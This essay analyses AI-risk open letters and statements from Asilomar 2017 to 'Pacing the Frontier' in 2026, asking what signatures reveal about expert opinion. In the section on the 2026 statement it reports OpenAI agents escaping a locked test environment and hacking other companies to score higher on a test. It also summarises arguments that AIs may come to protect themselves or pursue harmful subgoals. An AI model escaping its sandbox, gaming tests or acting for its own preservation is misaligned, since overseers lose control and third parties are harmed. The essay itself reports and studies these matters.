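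Tegmark writes that most participants felt comfortable endorsing all 23 principles on the sign-up sheet. If each principle had only 90 per cent support, and dissent on one was independent of dissent on the others, hardly any participants could have endorsed the full list without reservations. Either many principles had much more than 90 per cent support, or the dissenters overlapped, or some people signed despite having voted against some of the principles. The last explanation probably accounts for at least a few signatures, since the sheet covered the whole list and most people will sign a document even if they disagree with one or two sentences.

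### Disagreement among the participants

In comments that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the list, Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, immediately accepted the capability caution principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. "Yet this principle bothers me", he added, because he took it to imply that AI might become superhumanly intelligent very soon and that people needed to worry about it. He thought this distracted from nearer problems, and was much more worried about job losses, or about a terrorist programming an AI to kill Americans, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself.

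The principle does not mention timing, so read literally it gave Weld nothing to object to. But FLI had put it first in a group about superintelligence and catastrophe, and he was right that readers would take it as a reason to prepare for them. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, read it that way. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and wanted people to assume that AI "will become maximally capable". Although both men endorsed the principle, they would have spent a research budget in nearly opposite ways.

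Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2009 panel, disliked discussions of superintelligence for much the same reason as Weld. He told a reporter, whose article OODA Loop excerpted, that they were "a distraction from what's real". The survey was a poor way to detect this kind of disagreement, because participants could accept or reject a sentence about superintelligence, but the published results do not show how much they thought superintelligence mattered compared with unemployment or privacy.

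Lin signed despite several reservations. He supported the list because he saw it as a "meta-analysis" of the earlier ones and thought the field needed somebody to consolidate them. But he found that "beneficial", in principle 1, could mean different things to different people, and that several principles treated ethics as adding up benefits, which can justify sacrificing a few people for many. He also doubted that there was an AI community that could share a vision. In his view AI was a patchwork of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others, with no common training or licensing. If he was right, there was no single profession for 90 per cent of the people at Asilomar to represent.

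Alexander's account is the most vivid, although a conference policy discouraged attributing remarks to individuals. He considered most of the draft principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. Some rolled their eyes and others became very invested. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each principle and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. His girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The quality of each table's moderator may therefore have affected which amendments reached the final survey.

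He was also unsure how much the agreement meant. In his view, the conference had made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He admired this as a way of making the subject respectable. One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety work from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly doing the same. The conference revealed existing support if there were many such people, and otherwise put some social pressure on everyone else. The survey, in which people judged each principle separately, is better evidence of what they believed than the applause or a sheet passed from hand to hand.

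As a further sign of agreement, Tegmark writes that all nine members of the main panel on superintelligence thought that people would probably develop it and that safety research was important. They included Selman, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. But the organisers chose the panel, which also included Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and they put Etzioni on a different one.

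### The thousands who signed later

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted the principles online and invited anyone to sign. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsers early on, including 880 AI or robotics researchers (38 per cent). A later FLI breakdown gives 1,200 researchers (34 per cent) and 2,342 others. FLI has since counted 5,720 signatures in all.

Participants at Asilomar could reject one principle and support the other 22, but later signatories could only sign the finished list as a whole or not sign it. Stephen Hawking, one of the best-known later signatories, is not listed among the attendees. The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to later signatories, because nobody counted refusals. It applies even less to California's legislators, who reprinted the list in a resolution available on LegiScan.

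### Self-regulation and the absent public

Blue and Hogan mainly object that FLI, like the biologists, left developers to set the terms of the debate. Jack Stilgoe makes the same complaint about the 1975 meeting in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*.

The best evidence in Blue and Hogan's article comes from a much less famous workshop, which the lawyer and ethicist Alexander Capron organised in 2000 to ask whether the biologists' approach was still useful. The participants, who included many of the original organisers, concluded that it was not. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, scientists' assurances about containment had failed to calm the public over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined the scientists' claim to govern themselves.

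The commercial problem was more severe for AI in 2017. The guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Musk, who had helped launch OpenAI, helped sponsor the conference and spoke on the superintelligence panel. People with a financial stake in AI can give good advice about it, but they have a reason to prefer voluntary principles to laws, and the 23 principles carry no penalties.

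Some of Blue and Hogan's other criticisms need correcting. They list Meredith Whittaker among the critics of the industry who were conspicuously absent, but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on the law panel, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker on the policy panel. They also describe the conference as focused on existential risk and doomsday speculation, but the organisers gave one afternoon to economics, one morning to law and ethics, and one afternoon to superintelligence, after a morning on how to create human-level AI. Only five of the 23 principles concern the longer term.

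But the other critics Blue and Hogan name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are not on the list of attendees. None of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, although Alexander lists biased algorithms among the topics people discussed. Blue and Hogan also point out that the privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. A wider group of participants might well have noticed both omissions.

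The Future of Life Institute invited public comment through its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, which has articles on individual principles, moderated comments and a request that people feel free to disagree. Commenters could not amend a principle or vote against it, because the participants had already settled the text.

Bill Hibbard, who had objected to the AAAI panel's reassurance in 2010, pointed out in SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that people disagree about what makes a society healthy, so the principle on protecting social and civic processes could mean many things. He argued that unless companies disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principle reasonably. FLI's Anthony Aguirre regarded vagueness as a strength at this stage. He told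 Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial AI "in many ways", as long as developers thought about the consequences of what they built. Such vagueness is sensible in a document meant to start a discussion, but it would be a serious weakness in one that replaced regulation.

Aguirre said FLI began with developers because, although it wanted a very diverse set of people involved, it also wanted the process to rest on the "expert knowledge" of those who understand what their systems can do and where they may be going. This is a good reason to consult developers about verifying a system or controlling one that improves itself. But they have no special knowledge of how to share prosperity or which ethical ideals are widely shared. Lin noticed that participants talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. Even on AI's future abilities,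 developers' record is mixed, since AI100's 2026 panel concluded that insiders had badly underestimated what larger models would do.

A more practical defence is that voluntary principles achieve nothing unless developers follow them, so it is worth getting developers' agreement early. Lin argued that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties, though he expected "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence. FLI could have had both the developers' agreement and a public contribution by opening its December 2016 draft to public comment before anyone voted. Instead, it sent the draft only to the people it had invited.

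## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Six years after the Asilomar vote, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit about a year old, asked people to accept or decline a single sentence. Anyone who signed agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence puts this risk alongside other dangers to whole societies and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. CAIS released the statement on 30 May 2023 with the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

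The Asilomar principle on existential risk left readers to judge the size of the risk. The 2023 statement names extinction, the worst possible outcome, and places it alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already worry about. It sounds much bolder, but it is less clear what it commits a signatory to.

### What a signatory accepts

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so anyone who signs accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that people can and should reduce it. They don't have to believe that the risk can be eliminated, or that slowing AI down is the way to reduce it. An executive who thinks the safest course is for his own company to develop advanced AI first could sign sincerely, and so could someone who wants that company closed.

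"Extinction" is precise about the outcome, although readers have to infer that it means human extinction. "From AI" covers almost any route to it. In an email quoted in Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, listed several routes, including people using AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. A biologist who fears engineered viruses and a computer scientist who fears machines that resist correction could therefore both agree with the statement while expecting quite different events.

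"A global priority" is even looser. The indefinite article allows any number of other priorities, and the phrase sets no budget. "Global" probably adds the most, since it implies that precautions in one company or country won't be enough. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out on the day of the statement's release that the sentence left out how severe the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do it.

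The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could mean that AI belongs on the same list or, more strongly, that it deserves as much effort. CAIS went further than either reading in the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which makes a claim about the size of the risk that nobody had agreed to by signing.

The comparison also does not require a high probability of extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the confirmed toll of Covid-19. Somebody who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and somebody who puts it at 50 per cent can both sign honestly, if they are willing to reason about expected deaths. Fortune (2025) later quoted Bengio as saying that catastrophes of this kind are so bad that even a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable.

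The statement also gives no date, so a person who expects the danger in 2090 has as much reason to sign as one who expects it in 2030. It compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have killed millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attack, so experts on those subjects have cases to study. The signatories were asking governments to take AI as seriously as these risks, even though the danger they feared from it had no precedent. That can be the right thing to do, but it relies heavily on the signatories' judgment.

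### How CAIS made the statement

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, proposed the one-sentence format because he thought it could win broader agreement than a letter. His author biography in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) credits him with having "initiated" the statement. CAIS wrote the text. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), it first went to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several leading AI companies, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed identities by email or personal contact before adding names.

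Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but might disagree about specific dangers and remedies. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". If each of 30 proposals had independently put off 5 per cent of the people willing to sign, only about a fifth would have remained.

In a preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures took such risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries privately and thinks her colleagues would laugh keeps quiet, and her silence helps convince other worried researchers that they are alone. A public list of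 famous signatories can show them that others share their concern.

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he entered the field, he hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned about extinction, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. He said that for most of his time in AI, the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private. He thought that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

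If that is right, some of the apparent change since the AAAI panel of 2009 comes from people speaking more openly, and the list mostly revealed opinions they already had. But social pressure can also keep people from expressing doubt. Once Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives have signed, a junior employee at one of the executives' companies who thinks the idea is silly has some reason not to say so. The names alone don't show how many people were in either position.

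### The evidence CAIS published separately

Neither the sentence nor the preamble cites any evidence. The only statistic in the press release measures public opinion. It comes from a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

CAIS did publish arguments elsewhere. Its website divided the risks into eight categories, among them AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and complete dependence on machines, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Shortly before the launch it also set out Bengio's account of how an AI might come to pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. DW summarised his four routes:

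- a malicious person gives the AI a harmful goal;
- a well-meaning person specifies a goal badly;
- the AI adopts subgoals that help it reach its target at too great a cost;
- over time, competition favours AIs that behave selfishly.

Hendrycks had developed the last of these into a paper, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) summarised in its newsletter a week after the launch. He borrowed three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fitter ones spread more. He argued that AI development meets all three, so competition will tend to favour systems that replace people and protect themselves. However, people choose which AI systems to copy, which makes the process look more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeding has mostly produced obedient animals. CAIS regarded this kind of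 selection as unavoidable but thought developers did not have to race. It illustrated this with an image from Katja Grace, another signatory, of a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the treasure risks breaking the ice and falling in, so even a selfish person has reason to go slowly.

Another argument compares AI with the brain. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years (close to 10⁹ seconds). Google had used about the same number to train its language model PaLM. CAIS conceded that exceeding this number would not guarantee any new ability. The newsletter also misstates the size of the largest models, giving them "hundreds of millions" of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its claim that the brain has about 1,000 times as many connections works only if the models had hundreds of billions.

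The newsletter also gives examples of AI speeding up AI research. In one study, programmers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished tasks 55 per cent faster, and a team at Google had improved a language model by training it on its own more confident answers. These examples are directly relevant to the 2009 panel's doubts, because the only recorded reason for them was that no existing project could lead to self-improving systems. They are still a long way from an intelligence explosion, since working faster doesn't in itself make the next improvement any bigger.

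The statement people signed included none of this, so a signatory could reject all four of Bengio's routes and everything in the newsletter. The list of signatories shows that these people were worried, but a reader who wants to know why has to look up what each of them wrote. Readers of AAAI's 2009 report had complained, fairly, that they couldn't check the reasons for its reassurance. Much the same complaint applies to the 2023 statement, though CAIS's own reasons were easy to find.

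### Who signed

The statement had more than 350 signatories at its launch, by Roose's count, and its page listed about 375 by the next day. CAIS labelled about 160 of the 375 "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest "Other Notable Figures", a category that included Sam Altman but also professors of law, physics, linguistics and art. Roose's description of the signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI is therefore too narrow.

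| Group, 31 May 2023 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI scientists at universities | 100 |
| Other academics | 155 |
| Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Google DeepMind | 60 |
| Everyone else | 60 |

People with posts at both a university and a company are in the university rows. The first row includes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The second includes the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, and Martin Hellman, who won the Turing Award for cryptography and was one of three winners CAIS counted among the signatories. Company signatories ranged from chief executives to research engineers. The last row includes a former president of Estonia, several charity directors and the musician Grimes.

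Academics therefore made up about two-thirds of the list, but most of them did not work on AI. A physicist's signature is some evidence that intelligent outsiders find the case for concern persuasive, but it isn't evidence about what AI researchers think. The 160 AI scientists on the list were a tiny part of a field with many thousands of members, so only a survey could show how common their view was.

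### The 2009 panel and the 2023 list

The 2008–2009 AAAI panel had 25 members. At most 24 could have signed the 2023 statement, because David Waltz died in 2012. Six signed it, all by the day after its launch.

| Panel members | Names |
|---|---|
| On the CAIS list | Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Bart Selman, Michael Wellman |
| Not on the list | Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Milind Tambe, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso |
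| Died before 2023 | David Waltz |

McAllester's signature is unsurprising because he had expected an "AI Chain Reaction" all along. Horvitz's and Selman's signatures are more interesting because they wrote the sentence about "overall skepticism", though they could have signed while still thinking extinction unlikely. They and Mackworth had also signed the April letter from AAAI's current and former leaders. That letter did not mention extinction, but the omission is weak evidence of what the three believed.

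Six out of 24 is a quarter, but the approval rate is unknown because CAIS did not publish a list of the people it approached. The rate would be 25% if CAIS asked all 24 and the other 18 declined or didn't answer, but 75% if it asked only eight.

A missing name is even weaker evidence of what someone believes. Some people never saw the text, some don't sign statements on principle, and some may have shared the worry but disliked the comparison with nuclear war. Neither Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, nor Elon Musk, who had signed a call for a pause in AI development two months earlier, is on the list, but nobody would conclude from this that they think AI is safe.

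There is direct evidence that one of the 18 disagreed. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Etzioni had called talk of superintelligence a distraction in 2017 and may well have thought the same of the new statement. The list alone does not show what the others thought.

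CAIS's page had a form for signing the statement but no way to record reservations or a refusal, so Ng published his dissent in his own newsletter. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. Readers learned this from journalists and from CAIS's remark that Meta's leaders were absent. At Asilomar, by contrast, a proposed principle could be rejected.

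### The objections and the replies

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Critics quoted in the press, from Human Rights Watch and other organisations, wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* lists exploited labour, stolen data and the resources AI consumes among the neglected harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to giving such prominence to the danger of AI acting on its own, especially when the warning came from people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

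Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once and need not choose between them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also endorsed some proposals from the critics' side. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, wanted developers to be legally liable for harm their systems cause and people to be able to override a system's decisions. CAIS argued that both measures would help with bias now and with more dangerous systems later.

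This reply is good on policy but weaker on attention. A law on human override could serve both purposes. Liability works less well for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, though it might discourage the carelessness that leads there. But Gebru and the others were also complaining about who gets heard, and a minister who has an hour for AI and uses it to discuss extinction has no time left for biased software. Neither side offered any measurements of whether that happened.

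Other critics suspected that the statement was advertising. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for somebody like Altman, because it made the product seem impressive. The suspicion is reasonable for the executives, who were racing to build the technology they warned about. It doesn't explain why the others signed, and about five in six of the early signatories did not work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Hinton had just resigned from Google. Bengio wrote in an email to The Logic that he signed such letters to protect democracy and humanity from AI's immediate and potential threats, and that he had no affiliation with the non-profits behind them.

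The more serious version of this charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments that a start-up could not, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and he had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law before partly backing down. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately answer a question from the Los Angeles Times about who paid for it.

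The accusation of regulatory capture fits some executives' lobbying much better than it fits the statement. The statement contains no request for licences or any other rule, and CAIS was also backing liability for developers, which would cost the largest companies a great deal. The statement was the idea of Krueger, an unlikely agent of the industry who now argues that building AI that could go rogue and kill people is criminal endangerment and that prosecutors should consider charges. Still, because the statement names no remedy, people can cite it in support of very different ones. Altman could use the same 22 words to argue for licences that Krueger could use against OpenAI.

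Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized the ideas behind the statement, tracing them to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, the hope of improving on the human body and mind, and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Torres told The Logic that people who think this way expect either "complete annihilation, or utopia". Several signatories do hold such views, including the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who have argued for longtermism. But the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true, and people can object to human extinction without a theory about the distant future.

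Others thought the warning premature because they considered AI not advanced enough to threaten anyone's existence. They pointed out that confident predictions about self-driving cars had failed. Hendrycks answered in the press release that people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". Both are examples of warnings that came true, but it is just as easy to find technological scares that came to nothing, such as biologists' worries about recombinant DNA in 1975.

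### Changes since 2023

The sentence and its preamble were unchanged on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website in January 2026. The list of signatories had grown to nearly 700 names by October 2024. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu joined after the launch, and CAIS placed them seventh and eighth, which suggests that it arranges the top of the page to impress readers. Ray Kurzweil signed within about a week of the launch. Later additions also included researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, two co-founders of Musk's company xAI, and two Meta employees who were not top executives.

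Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) list of signatories on 31 May 2023 but not in October 2024. CAIS gave no reason there, and a clerical error is as plausible as a change of mind. All the other early signatories were still listed, but that doesn't mean they all still agreed with the statement. Nobody has to renew their signature, and Dennett, for example, was still listed six months after his death.

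Some of the best-known signatories have since repeated the warning. At a summit in New Delhi, Russell told the news agency AFP that companies were in an "arms race" that could, at worst, end in human extinction (Fortune, 2026). *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bengio warned of extinction by machines with "preservation goals" of their own and put the danger within ten years. The 2023 statement included neither a cause nor a timeframe.

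Krueger has moved furthest from his own compromise. In January 2026, Krueger (2026) called reducing the risk an "overriding priority", arguing that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This places AI above pandemics and nuclear war, rather than alongside them as in the 2023 statement. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and he wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do. By March he was calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it runs on, a demand that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would have been very unlikely to sign.

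## Letters that asked for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

Two months before CAIS released its one-sentence statement on extinction, FLI asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Sam Altman, whose company would have had to stop such training, signed the CAIS statement but not FLI's letter.

Signing a warning requires accepting only that a danger deserves attention, while someone who signs a demand should also think that the proposed measure would reduce the danger, is feasible and is worth its drawbacks. People who share the concern may doubt any of these points, so a refusal to sign is weak evidence that someone feels safe. Readers should also be able to learn from a demand what its signatories want, although many people who signed FLI's letter turned out not to want what it asked for.

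### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023 and published it six days later. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The words "at least" mattered because hardly anyone could have expected protocols of that quality by September.

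The letter also made many requests of policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Signing meant endorsing all of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. They included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009, Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at DeepMind.

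The letter had footnotes, unlike the extinction sentence. FLI cited 12 works for its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. About eight deal with AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals, and the rest with nearer-term problems such as biased language models and lost jobs. Two of the 12 are books by backers of the letter, Russell and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. For the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, FLI relied on OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

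Some of the cited researchers objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut pointed out, as her paper had argued, that AI doesn't need to reach human level to worsen dangers such as nuclear war. Tegmark replied that citing someone means only that they endorse the footnoted sentence, not the whole letter. This defence doesn't quite work, because the sentence was about human-competitive AI and her paper was about existing AI. It works even less well for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which had warned against describing language models as if they had human-like minds. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, whom FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

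The list of names caused more immediate trouble because somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added signatures. Brandon Gorrell, writing for Pirate Wires, found Altman and Bill Gates at the top of an early version, which made it look as if Altman were asking his own company to stop. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too.

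Other false names included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun of Meta, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun was one of the letter's best-known opponents. FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up with the checks, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. By 5 May it was showing 27,565 signatures.

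### Why people signed it

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked some of the early signatories what they had meant. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said people sign a document like this if they agree with it on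 average.

They signed mainly to get attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders treated AI as too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, since he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Their worries were mostly about the present or near future: misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software engineer, was an exception. He opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too much.

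Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and acknowledged that the sample was very small and biased. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and signatories with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. The percentage of all signatories who wanted a pause is therefore still unknown. But even a small sample can show that a person may sign a letter while disagreeing with almost all of it. Vardi is on FLI's list of its most prominent signatories, where readers would assume he supported the text.

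His case also suggests that a demand divides people by their opinion of the remedy only if they treat the demand as a real proposal. Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that AI development was moving too fast, and no signatory thought it could be left entirely to the market. Readers can probably infer no more than that from an early expert signature on the letter, which asked for a good deal more.

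### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next major demand, in October 2025, was much shorter and, in one respect, much stronger. It asked people to support "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it.

The pause letter called for a pause with a minimum length and a narrow target, whereas the prohibition has no end date and can be lifted only if both scientists and the public are persuaded. FLI did not specify which scientists count or how many must agree for a consensus. If FLI used the 90 per cent threshold from its Asilomar conference, slightly more than a tenth of the scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely, while under a two-thirds threshold it would take more than a third. The statement also does not name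 anyone to enforce the ban or to judge whether the conditions have been met.

The first condition also makes the statement easier to sign. The International AI Safety Report showed that its experts disagreed that year about whether people would lose control of AI, so there was clearly no consensus that superintelligence would be safe. A scientist who thought the danger small could accept this and support the prohibition as a precaution. But someone who thinks superintelligence would bring enormous benefits has to accept a delay in getting them, and consensus may be hard to reach under a prohibition because researchers would have to rely on theory and experiments on weaker systems.

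In the statement's short preamble, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists concerns that range from people becoming economically obsolete to losing their freedom, their control over AI or their lives. The statement's stated aim was to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". CAIS had also tried to create common knowledge in 2023, to make worry about AI respectable, and FLI now did so to support a ban.

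Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. This breadth is useful evidence about the second condition, public support, but provides very little evidence about the first. Most respondents to AAAI's survey had opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control it. That question set a stricter condition and concerned less advanced AI, but the result is a reason not to treat the statement as the view of most AI researchers.

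### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to Notebookcheck. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the total soon rose to 1,171 and then past 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Laura Weidinger of Google, whose research on language models FLI had cited in the pause letter, also signed.

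Their request was milder than either of FLI's. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI doing AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7 San Francisco's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), therefore overstates their request. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

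The signatories relied on the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and on their own positions inside those companies. They cited no research. Recent events made their case more persuasive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several, including Anthropic's disclosure in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Outsiders could read about both events but could not check how close the companies were to automating the rest of AI research.

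#### What share of employees signed

Only employees of particular companies could sign the statement, so the proportion of them who supported it can be estimated. Andrew Trask made a rough count on the first evening by searching the list of names for each company and taking its number of employees from LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

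| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

These figures are better than any available for the earlier letters, but the 96 per cent of employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. The employee totals include lawyers, salespeople and others who may never have seen the text, and some people signed later. The share who signed was certainly higher among senior researchers. Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so it is slightly misleading to say the list reflects the opinion of "AI company employees".

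Pressure from employers could also have encouraged people to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement once it was public, so their employees were hardly defying management by signing. Signing may have taken more courage at Google and Meta, which did not endorse the statement that day.

#### Comments beside the signatures

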